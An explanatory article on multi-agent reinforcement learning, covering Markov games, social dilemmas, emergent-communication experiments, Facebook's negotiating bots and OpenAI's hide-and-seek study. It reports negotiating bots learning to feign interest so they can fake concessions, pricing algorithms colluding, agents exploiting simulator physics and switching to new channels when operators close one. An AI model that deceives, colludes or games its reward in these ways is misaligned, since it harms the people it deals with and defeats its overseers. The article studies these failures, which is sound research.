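# Training many AI agents in a shared simulated world: what they learn to communicate and coordinate, and the risks of their learning from one another

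## How many agents are trained in one simulated world

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in one environment, such as a board game, a simulated warehouse, a market or a computer system. Each program's results depend partly on what the others do, so each has to learn about the others as well as the environment. Engineers use the method to train teams of robots and game-playing programs. Other researchers are more interested in behaviour that nobody programmed, such as signalling, division of labour and conventions. The mathematics goes back to the 1950s, but the field grew fastest after the mid-2010s, when researchers brought neural networks into it.

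### One learner, then several

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with an example from the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), in which robots collect apples on a grid. In the simplest case, there is one robot, controlled by a program called the agent. The agent observes the grid and picks one of six actions (up, down, left, right, collect, do nothing). Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. In a toy problem the policy can be a table. In most current work it is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input.

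When the robot collects an apple, the environment returns a reward, which is a number, say +1. The agent begins by acting at random. Over many rounds of the task, known as episodes, reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Later rewards also count, but they are discounted. The agent is trained to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an apple ten steps away is worth about 0.90 of an apple now.

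One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow action a in state s. After every step the program shifts that estimate a little towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the shift. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries a random one.

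Suppose the grid has three robots, and every robot and every apple has a level. Robots can collect an apple only if they stand next to it and their levels add up to at least the apple's level, so some apples require two robots. Each robot has six possible actions, so a single program controlling all three would have to choose among 6³ = 216 combinations at each step, or 7,776 with five robots. If each robot has its own agent, each agent chooses among only six actions, but the agents have to coordinate.

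The usual formal model is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, carried it over to learning agents in 1994. It consists of

- a set of states S;
- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everybody's actions;
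- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′).

With one agent, this definition reduces to the Markov decision process, the standard model for a single learner. The definition was used for toy grids, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses it to describe the training of present-day multi-agent systems. A common extension gives each agent only a partial view of the state. An agent may then know something its teammates do not, so it can help for them to communicate.

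### The moving target

Take two agents and look at the game from the side of agent 1. If it ignores the other agent and treats everything outside itself as scenery, the world it experiences is

T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over the actions a₂ that agent 2 might take. The simulator's own rules, T, stay fixed. But agent 2's policy, π₂, sits inside the sum, and it changes whenever agent 2 learns. So agent 1's world changes even though nobody has touched the simulator.

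Rock-paper-scissors shows how an agent's best move changes as its opponent learns. A win pays +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose agent 2 plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Paper then earns agent 1 an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4, so agent 1 gradually plays more paper. Agent 2's best reply is now scissors. Once agent 2 has learned to play scissors 60% of the time and rock only 20%, paper earns agent 1 an average of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, even though playing paper was the right choice when agent 1 learned it. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same pattern, which can continue as each agent keeps adapting to the other. Researchers call this the moving-target problem, or non-stationarity.

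The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that each agent's world changes because the other agents are learning in structured ways. An agent can average out ordinary noise by collecting more experience, but old experience of an opponent that has since adapted can mislead it. Theory for this setting is therefore limited, and Albrecht and colleagues report that every known proof that such learning converges applies only to restricted kinds of game, and mostly to particular algorithms.

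Training agents separately often works better in practice than the theory guarantees. The textbook includes a test with two robots on an 11-by-11 grid and two apples, one light enough for a single robot and one that needs both. Two separate Q-learners, neither of which took the other's learning into account, found the best joint plan, which takes 13 steps. They learned faster than a central program that had to try 36 joint actions in each state.

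Littman's 1994 experiment qualifies that result by showing that an agent's performance with one set of co-players can be a poor guide to its performance with others. He built a soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid, in which two players move at the same time and a player carrying the ball loses it by moving into the other's square. He trained one Q-learning policy against a random opponent and another against a second Q-learner, for a million steps each. Both then beat a random player in more than 99% of games. Next he froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The frozen policies won none of their games, out of roughly 5,500 for one and 1,200 for the other. Two policies trained with a method that plans for the worst possible opponent still won 35% and 37.5% of games against their own challengers. The Q-learning policies failed partly because Q-learning settles on one fixed action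 per state, and every fixed attack in this game has a perfect defence. Testing against the random player had not revealed this weakness.

### Shared, opposed and mixed rewards

The designer decides how the agents' rewards relate. If every robot gets +1 whenever any robot collects an apple, the reward is shared and the robots are a team. In chess the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, so the rewards are opposed (a zero-sum game). Most situations are mixed. For example, if only the robots that collect an apple get the reward, each robot has a reason to reach the light apples first but still needs help with the heavy ones.

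When agents share a reward, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed to earning it, which is called the credit-assignment problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sees a resource and walks away from it just as its teammate picks up another. Because both agents receive the reward, training reinforces the first agent's habit of walking away.

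Even when the agents' interests don't conflict, learning can lead them to the worse of two stable arrangements. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 points each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Early in training both choose more or less at random, so hunting the stag yields 2 on average and hunting hares yields 2.5. Both therefore drift towards hares, and once both are hunting them, neither gains by switching alone.

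The prisoner's dilemma is harsher. Each agent either cooperates or defects. In each cell, the first number is agent 1's reward and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

Agent 1 does better by defecting whether agent 2 cooperates (0 against −1) or defects (−3 against −5). The same is true for agent 2, so if both agents follow their own interest, each gets −3 when each could have got −1. A social dilemma is any situation like this, where each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

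The table does not determine what learning agents will do, though. When the game repeats, a policy can depend on past moves. The famous example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates if the other agent cooperated last time and defects if it defected. Albrecht and colleagues cite an idealised analysis in which the play of two Q-learners in this game can fail to settle, and the learners earn more on average than they would by both defecting.

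Designers also choose the co-players. In self-play, an agent trains against or alongside current or past copies of itself. The backgammon program TD-Gammon trained this way and reached champion level in the 1990s. As the copies improve, each faces stronger opponents. The resulting sequence of increasingly hard tasks, which no designer specified, is called an autocurriculum. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that some authors use "self-play" more loosely, for agents that merely share a learning algorithm.

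### How agents learn from one another

In all the examples so far, agents learn from each other through changes to their weights. An agent's reward depends on how a co-player behaves, so training adjusts the agent's weights to that behavior, and the changes remain after the co-player is gone. The co-player doesn't have to demonstrate or communicate anything for this to happen.

An agent can also copy what it sees a co-player do, such as taking a certain path to the apples. Earlier training may have made it a good imitator, but it can learn a new path within one episode, without any change to its weights.

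An agent can also read what another has written, such as a message, a shared file or a code comment. The writer no longer has to be present, and any number of agents can read the same note. If the note is in ordinary language, people can read it too. Agents that OpenAI was training in 2026 passed notes of this kind to each other. Training may also reward agents for leaving useful notes and for acting on them, which adjusts their weights to make both more likely.

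How to stop a bad habit from spreading depends on which of these is at work. Ending training stops the weights from changing, but trained agents can still copy one another and read shared notes. Deleting a shared file removes the notes but doesn't undo what the agents' weights have already learned in training.

In much recent research, experimenters take trained language models, give each one a role, and let them interact without training them further. This mostly removes the moving-target problem because, as *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, co-players with fixed policies are in effect part of the environment. A language model's behaviour can still shift as its conversation grows, but its weights don't change. Littman's challengers are an intermediate case, since each one learned while facing a frozen opponent.

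The two kinds of experiment support different conclusions. If agents that started from random behaviour end up with a working signal, the shared world and its rewards produced it, and the experimenter can check this by changing the reward and training again. If two finished language models cooperate, the habit may come from the human writing they were trained on, their later training as assistants, or the wording of the prompt. An experiment with finished models can therefore show how they behave together, but not that they learned the behaviour by interacting.

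### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies failures in groups of agents by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same outcome. The two hunters stuck on hares come close to it. The report demonstrates it with driving. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another copy on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning. The models were placed together only after training, and the researchers had built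 in the clash on purpose, so the experiment shows that such a failure can happen, but doesn't measure how common it is. But agents with different owners will often meet this way, without any shared training.

The report uses "conflict" to mean any outcome among agents with partly different goals where at least one could have done better without making another worse off. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is one example, because each agent would get −1 instead of −3 if both cooperated. Another is a lake whose users have caught all the fish. Hammond and colleagues observe that making each agent faithful to its own user does not remove the problem if the users' interests diverge.

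Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, typically at somebody else's expense. The standard example comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose by 28% after adoption, compared with 9% across all markets with some competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to set collusive prices, though the collusion is inferred from the prices themselves. Such collusion requires no messages between the stations and no intention on the part of their owners, because an algorithm that learns from profit can discover on its own that undercutting a rival is unprofitable.

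According to the report, miscoordination should fade as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. The report offers less hope for conflict and collusion, which arise from what the agents stand to gain and could get worse as agents become more capable.

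## Experiments in which agents invent their own signals

When one agent can see something its teammate cannot, a signal could help both if they use it the same way. Researchers in emergent communication study how agents come to share a signal when no designer has given it a meaning.

### Two states, two signals, two acts

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case in his 1969 book *Convention*. A coin toss puts the world in state 1 or state 2. A speaker sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. A listener sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both get a reward of 1 if the act matches the state and 0 if it doesn't.

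If the speaker and listener both play at random, they succeed half the time. The speaker has four fixed rules to choose from (A for state 1 and B for state 2, the reverse, always A, always B), and so does the listener, which makes 16 pairs of rules. Two pairs always succeed, two always fail and the other twelve succeed half the time. The two that always succeed are equally good codes, since A can stand for either state.

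Agents that start from random behaviour have trouble finding either code. Suppose the speaker sends signals at random and the listener ignores them. The listener's act then matches the state half the time. Neither agent can improve on this by changing alone, because the signals contain no information for the listener to use and the speaker can't influence a listener that ignores it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

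Small, simultaneous changes help only a little. Suppose the speaker sends A with probability ½ + ε in state 1 and ½ − ε in state 2, and the listener chooses act 1 with probability ½ + δ after A and ½ − δ after B. Their success rate is then

½ + 2εδ

If either ε or δ is zero, the other makes no difference. If both are 0.05, success rises from 50% to 50.5%, an increase that is hard to detect when rewards are noisy. The agents have to find matching habits by chance at about the same time, which researchers call the joint exploration problem.

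The problem is worse when one act is a good guess without any signal, as Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose state 1 comes up 90% of the time. A listener that always chooses act 1 is right 90% of the time, so it should choose act 2 on hearing B only if the speaker picks the correct signal more than 90% of the time. Until the speaker is that accurate, the listener does best to ignore it, so the speaker gets no extra reward for improving. Many training methods also give agents a small reward for varied behaviour, to keep them exploring, and this pushes the speaker back towards signalling at random.

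### Passing gradients through the channel

Earlier researchers had mostly relied on hand-written rules or on evolutionary search in very small tasks. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues trained deep neural networks to develop signals and compared two ways of training them.

Reinforced inter-agent learning treats sending a message as one more action. At each step, an agent's network takes in its observation, the message it has received and a memory of the episode. The network estimates the value of every physical action and every message, and the agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest values. Q-learning then adjusts the estimates according to the team's reward. The sender can judge a message only by that reward, which also depends on what the listener did.

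Foerster and colleagues use a simple game to show how this can fail. Two agents each see a random bit. Agent 1 sends one bit to agent 2, which then chooses between two numbered acts. The reward is +1 or −1, depending on whether the sum of the two observed bits and the act's number is even or odd. Until agent 2 has learned what the message means, +1 and −1 are equally likely after either message, so both messages have an average reward of zero and training favours neither.

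Differentiable inter-agent learning gets around this by connecting the two networks during training:

1. The sender's network puts out a real number, m, instead of choosing a symbol.
2. The program adds random noise to m and squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1.
3. That number goes straight into the listener's network, which uses it to estimate the values of its own actions.
4. When the reward arrives, the program calculates the error in the listener's estimate. It traces the error back through the listener's weights, through the message and into the sender's weights. This tracing is backpropagation, the usual way of training a neural network, and the quantities it passes back are gradients.
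5. After training, the agent sends 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise.

The sender therefore learns which way its message should have changed. In the two-bit game these corrections don't cancel out, because they depend on what the listener saw and did.

The noise is needed because step 5 rounds m to a single bit. Without noise, a network could pack a lot of information into the exact value of m, and rounding would destroy it. Noise makes nearby values hard to tell apart, so only values that are far apart work as different messages. Foerster and colleagues found that the values of m bunched in the middle of the range without noise, but split into two clusters with it, which rounding leaves almost intact.

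One of the tests was a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden puts a randomly chosen prisoner in a room with a light switch, and the prisoners go free if one of them correctly announces that all have been there. The switch is their only means of communication. With three prisoners, both methods found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes. Agents trained by the differentiable method used the switch from day three onwards to show whether one or two prisoners had already visited. With four prisoners, agents with separate networks trained by the message-as-action method did no better than agents with no switch. In another game, each agent had to convey a handwritten digit to its partner one bit at a time. Only the differentiable method worked, and its agents developed a binary code for the digits.

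Passing gradients between agents requires access to the internals of both networks, which agents with different owners would not normally have. Eccles and colleagues object that sharing gradients effectively turns several agents into one. The 2016 results are good evidence that neural networks can learn a code, but weaker evidence that separate learners would agree on one.

### Symbols, pointing and pushing

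A year later, *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) put signalling agents in a world where they could also move, a flat space with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting the blue agent to go to the red landmark, and the agent that had to act often didn't know the goal. At each step an agent could move, direct its gaze and emit one of 20 symbols. Each agent saw the world from its own randomly rotated viewpoint, so it could not simply send coordinates. The agents shared a reward and ran copies of the same policy, which was trained by passing gradients through the symbols and the simulated physics.

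With symbols, the agents scored −0.39 on test worlds, where 0 is the best possible score. Without symbols, and unable to see one another, they scored −0.92 because they could only head for the middle of the landmarks. The trained agents used separate symbols for actions, for landmark colours and, in larger groups, for one another. A typical message meant "go to, red, blue agent", although the researchers supplied the English labels. The symbol for the action usually came first, which let the listener set off towards the middle while it waited for the colour. When a world had only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it.

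This combining of symbols did not come from the need to cooperate alone. Twenty symbols were enough to give each meaning in these small worlds a symbol of its own, so Mordatch and Abbeel added a pressure towards a small vocabulary. The program counts how often the agents have used each symbol, nₖ times out of n, and gives it the probability

p(cₖ) = nₖ / (α + n − 1)

where α is a constant that leaves some probability for unused symbols. Each time an agent uses a symbol, the program adds log p(cₖ) to the reward. Using a symbol that makes up half of all messages costs about 0.7, while one that makes up a hundredth costs about 4.6. Common symbols therefore become more common, rare ones die out, and the agents have to combine the few that are left. Simply allowing fewer symbols from the start did not work, because training got stuck with symbols that mixed up several concepts. The researchers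 also rewarded agents for predicting one another's goals from the messages, which favours clear messages.

The researchers then took the symbols away and let the agents see each other. One agent would look at a landmark, and its partner would go there. When the researchers hid where the agents were looking, the agent with the goal walked to the landmark itself and its partner followed. When the partner could neither see nor hear, the other agent pushed it to the landmark. The reward depended only on reaching the goal, so training reinforced whatever still worked. If an operator closes one channel between agents, the agents may learn to use another.

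### Whether a message does anything

A chart of which symbol agents use in which situation is only half of the evidence that they communicate. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two conditions that communication must meet. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes the behaviour of the agent that receives it. Most of the measures in use at the time captured only signalling.

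Their experiment shows how far apart the two can be. Two agents played one-round games in which each could see the whole table of payoffs, and the payoffs changed every round. Before acting, each sent a symbol. The researchers measured how much a symbol reveals about the sender's own next action, using the mutual information

I = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

where the sum runs over all actions a and messages m. It is zero if the two are unrelated. In games with two actions it came to about 0.20, and one agent seemed to be announcing its moves. The researchers then repeated the training, but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent received it. The measure again came to about 0.20, even though no message could have had any effect.

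The correlation was a by-product of the network's design. The same layers produced both the action and the message, and they had already sorted situations by which action to take. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for actions and messages, the measure fell to 0.03.

To test whether the receiver is listening, the experimenter has to control the messages it gets. The causal influence of communication uses the same formula, but a is now the receiver's action, and the experimenter feeds the receiver each possible message in turn while keeping the game the same. In 89% of the two-action games and nearly all of the eight-action ones, the result was within 2% of its value for a message with no effect. The messages were also redundant, since a separate network could predict an agent's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

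Switching off the channel and watching the score is a less reliable test, since a trained network may fail only because it has never met a blank input. Comparing the agents with others trained without a channel can also mislead. According to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), the extra network parts that come with a channel may help agents learn even if they transmit nothing. Positive listening is also a weak test, because an agent passes if even one message changes its behaviour. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) makes this point and adds a version of the definition that accounts for how sensitively an agent listens.

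### Paying agents to signal and to listen

Eccles and colleagues turned the two conditions into training targets, to give each agent a reason to start using the channel before the other did. The speaker's target favours messages that vary overall but depend on what the speaker has seen. The program runs the listener's policy once with the real messages and once with blanks, and the listener's target favours a difference between the two results. Neither target alone makes the messages useful, and reacting to a meaningless symbol usually does harm. The targets are meant only to get the agents away from babbling, so that ordinary reward can then make the messages useful.

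The experiments used two tasks, with 50 training runs for each condition. In the first, the speaker saw one handwritten digit and the listener another, and the listener had to give the sum. Without communication, the listener could be right one time in ten. In the second, a treasure lay at the end of one of four tunnels. Only one agent could reach the treasure, and it had to search for it, while the other could find it easily. The table gives the share of runs in which useful communication developed.

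| Added training target | Adding digits | Treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listener only | 88% | 64% |
| Speaker only | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The resulting codes were often crude. In a typical treasure-hunt run, the finder signalled only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel. When it sent the symbol for "yes", the treasure was there about 75% of the time. The collector still responded to the signal. When the researchers fixed the channel on that symbol, the collector took 36 steps on average to reach the rightmost tunnel, compared with about 101 otherwise.

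An earlier proposal was to pay an agent for changing what others do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agent k the reward r = αe + βc, where e comes from the environment, c measures influence, and α and β set the weight of each. The influence term is

cₖ = Σ D_KL [ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

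summed over every other agent j. The first distribution gives the probability of each action by agent j in its situation sⱼ, given what agent k has just done. The second averages over everything agent k might have done instead. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second, and is zero if they are the same.

Suppose agent j goes north with probability 0.8 if agent k moves and 0.2 if agent k stands still, and agent k does each half the time. On average, agent j goes north with probability 0.5. If agent k moves, it earns 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19. If agent j ignores agent k, agent k earns nothing. To reward influential messages, the researchers replaced agent k's action, aₖ, with the symbol that agent k sent one step earlier.

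The calculation requires knowing how agent j would have responded if agent k had acted differently. At first, the program read this from agent j's network. In a later version, each agent had a second network that learned to predict the other agents' next actions, and the agent used those predictions to calculate its own influence. The agents could then train separately.

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward for influence in Cleanup and Harvest, two social dilemmas about gathering apples. Groups trained with it collected more in total than groups trained without it. In one Cleanup run, an agent rewarded for influence learned to move only when it was heading for an apple and to stand still otherwise, so a neighbour could infer from its movement that there was an apple outside the neighbour's view. When the agents also had a symbol channel, the best setting in Cleanup trained the messages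 on influence alone, not on apples collected. Agents that were more open to influence also received more reward (a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest).

Jaques and colleagues argue that influential messages have to be useful, because a listener trained only on its own reward would learn to ignore useless ones. They add that this may hold only when agents meet repeatedly, so that a speaker who misleads loses its influence. A physical action can be influential without being useful, as when one agent gets in another's way. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that a reward for influence counts an effect on others whether or not anyone benefits. Its agents instead seek control over their own future states.

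The reward also did little when Eccles and colleagues tried versions of it on their two tasks. It failed in all 50 runs of the digit task and brought no significant improvement in the treasure hunt. They explain that if the listener responds to each symbol in a fixed way, the most influential symbol is the same whatever the speaker has seen, so a speaker can maximise influence without conveying anything.

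### Partners and strangers

A code that works between two agents may be useless with a third. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this with agents that learned separately, sharing no weights or gradients. Two agents moved on a 5-by-5 grid that held two items with different scores. Each could see only the 3-by-3 area around it, and only one item's score. They earned a shared reward of +1, plus a bonus for speed, for picking up the higher-scoring item at the same moment, and got −1 if they failed. They couldn't see each other, but each could send one of four symbols at every step.

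The researchers then paired each trained agent either with another agent from its training group or with an exact copy of itself.

| Training | Success with another agent | Success with own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents, sometimes paired with their own copies | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents | 97.7% | 94.4% |

In the first group, each agent had learned to send one code and respond to another, which was enough to earn the reward because an agent never had to understand its own messages. The collapse is also a sign that the messages mattered, since a copy has the same foraging skills and differs from the usual partner mainly in the code it sends. Adding a third agent largely solved the problem without any play against copies. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues suggest that a common code becomes the best strategy once an agent has several partners.

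They also arranged 15 agents in a ring and trained each one only with its two neighbours. When the training included play with copies of themselves, agents could often cooperate with agents they had never met, though less well the further apart they were in the ring. Without such play, an agent's messages were sometimes more like those of a distant agent than those of its own neighbour, and the codes were not interchangeable. Agents can therefore learn to work with strangers, depending on whom they trained with, but, as with Littman's soccer players, a high score with familiar partners doesn't show that they have.

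A simple statistical classifier could recover an item's score and position from the messages better than chance, which shows that the agents were signalling. The researchers also compared groups trained with and without the channel, on trials where both items had high scores and an agent couldn't easily judge from its own item alone. Agents that could send messages succeeded 85% of the time. Agents that could see each other but not send messages succeeded 60% of the time, apparently by reading each other's movements, and agents that could do neither succeeded 40% of the time.

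Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues conclude that the codes have five features of human language, including displacement, the ability to refer to things that are not present. The evidence for displacement comes from a second game, in which messages indicated where and when an item had appeared earlier. This ability is real but far short of human language, and the agents had only four symbols and two items to deal with.

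### The Facebook bots that drifted from English

All these agents began with meaningless symbols, but in *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook (2017) started with English. They collected 5,808 written negotiations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls, each without knowing what the items were worth to the other. They trained a neural network to imitate these conversations, then had it practise against another copy by reinforcement learning, with the value of its share as the reward.

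When training updated both agents, their language drifted away from English. The researchers therefore froze one agent as an imitator of people, and gave the other one update on the human conversations after every four reinforcement-learning updates. They described the drift and the frozen partner in their June 2017 paper, and Facebook explained both safeguards in its announcement.

On 20 June *The Atlantic* printed one of the drifted conversations, and a Facebook spokesperson told the magazine that such exchanges sometimes still ended in a deal. A linguist's post on Language Log, *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, takes its title from a line that one bot kept repeating with small changes. Six weeks later the story resurfaced in alarmist coverage. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reported that some journalists had implied that Facebook shut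 the bots down before a superintelligence could emerge. It also cited a British tabloid that asked whether machines were taking over and an Australian broadcaster that spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency", and it dismissed the panic. The Independent reported that the researchers had ended the chats because they wanted bots that could talk to people, not out of fear.

It is not clear that the bots had invented a language. SlashGear's *Facebook's AIs Made Their Own Language, But Researchers Killed It* presented the garbled sentences as a shortcut to faster understanding. The repetitions might have stood for quantities, or might equally have been noise. To find out, someone would have had to change the number of repetitions and see whether the other bot's offer changed, as in the tests by Lowe and colleagues. Reaching a deal doesn't settle the question, because two bots can arrive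 at the same division out of habit, without using the messages. The linguist at Language Log thought the text resembled what Google Translate produced when given nonsense, and doubted that it had the structure of a human language, though he had too little information to be sure.

The reason for the drift is clearer. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, as saying, "There was no reward to sticking to English language." In the signalling game, if the speaker and the listener both swap A and B, their reward stays the same. With ten words and ten meanings there are 10! = 3,628,800 equally successful codes, and only one of them matches English. Two agents that start from English begin with that code, but a reward for success alone does nothing to keep them there. Each update shifts their use of words a little, perhaps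 only because an odd phrase happened to come before a good deal. As long as the other agent adjusts as well, the shift doesn't reduce their reward. If there were a penalty for long messages, agents could earn more reward with a private shorthand than with English.

Freezing one agent removes this freedom. The frozen agent has learned only from human conversations, so an agent whose words drift too far from English will lose deals. The updates on human conversations directly make English more probable, whatever the reward. Together, the two methods kept the bots fluent enough that most people who negotiated with them didn't realise they were talking to a machine. But some drift remained. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on human conversations after reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues caution that this may reflect different negotiating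 choices rather than worse English.

Bots that were kept to human language still learned to deceive, even though people could read every word. Lewis and colleagues found that the bots sometimes feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. Nobody had programmed them to do this.

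## The hide-and-seek experiment and coordination without language

Two years after Facebook's negotiating bots, which communicated in words, OpenAI published an experiment in which agents learned to work as teams without any way to send messages. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. The experiment remains the standard example of agents setting one another ever harder problems, and a later proposal for training safe AI is modeled on it.

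### Six strategies

The arena contains rooms, walls, and boxes and ramps that agents can push around. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. An agent can move, grab an object, or lock an object in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each agent sees only what is in front of it and in its line of sight. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers can't move, which gives the hiders time to rearrange the arena. Neither team gets any reward during this time. At every later step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward.

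These rules give each hider a reason to protect its teammates. If one hider stays out of sight throughout but the seekers can see its teammate half the time, both hiders earn an average of ½ − ½ = 0. The rules don't reward any agent for touching a box.

The agents started from random behaviour and trained by self-play. OpenAI's post about the experiment, *emergent tool use*, explains that when the training program estimated an agent's future reward, it could use information about objects and other agents that the agent couldn't see. During play, each agent relied on its own observations and memory. Over several hundred million games, the agents developed six strategies, one after another.

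| Games so far (approximate) | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and walls, and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Move a ramp to the shelter and climb over the wall |
| 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps out of the way before building |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter |
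| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before the seekers can move |

Box surfing exploited a fault in the simulated physics. An agent moves by applying a force to its own body, and the simulator allowed this even when the agent was off the ground. An agent could therefore stand on a box, grip it and move it around. The hiders' last strategy was a defence against box surfing.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two more exploits. In an early version the arena had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the arena and penalised agents that strayed too far. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach. In both cases the hiders were doing what they were rewarded for, staying out of sight,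 and the mistake was in the simulated world. Competition is likely to expose such mistakes because training reinforces anything that beats the current opponents, whether or not the designers would call it cheating.

### Why opponents keep producing new problems

The name for this process came from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, which Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind had published six months earlier (2019). They ask the reader to imagine someone alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. Once the player discovers that the best solution is to place stones along the edge, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones produces a game that people have studied for millennia.

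A researcher who trains a single agent has to keep building new environments once the agent has mastered the old ones. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem". They suggest that a group of learners can avoid it, because whenever one changes its behaviour, the others face a new task.

In hide-and-seek, for example, a seeker that can use a ramp earns no more than one that can't while the hiders merely run, so training doesn't favour the skill. Once the hiders are behind locked boxes, a seeker that only chases gets −1 at every step. If it happens to get over the wall, it gets +1, and training makes whatever it did more likely. The hiders' change of strategy is another case of the moving-target problem, but here it is useful because it gives the seekers something new to learn.

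Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". An agent keeps doing what has worked best so far, and changes in its co-players push it into situations it would not otherwise have reached. Cooperation can also push agents into new situations. If a fishing community decides to punish people who overfish, it faces the new problem that each member would prefer somebody else to do the punishing.

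An autocurriculum can make a skill worth learning, but the agents still have to discover it by chance. After the first shelters appeared, the seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to use ramps. Learning also depended on how much experience went into each update. OpenAI found that with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 samples, the hiders never learned to defend against ramps in the number of games they played.

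For comparison, the researchers trained other agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. These agents moved objects around without obvious purpose, and their behaviour became less interesting as the researchers gave them more to keep track of. OpenAI concluded that competition was the more promising way to produce skills that people would recognise as useful. One game is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, though the difference between the two groups of agents was clear.

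### When the sequence stalls

An arms race may cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, without either side improving. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, found such a cycle among teams trained to play simulated football. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against team B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Elo, the rating system used in chess, ranked B first and A fifth out of ten, and would have predicted a 62% chance of B beating A.

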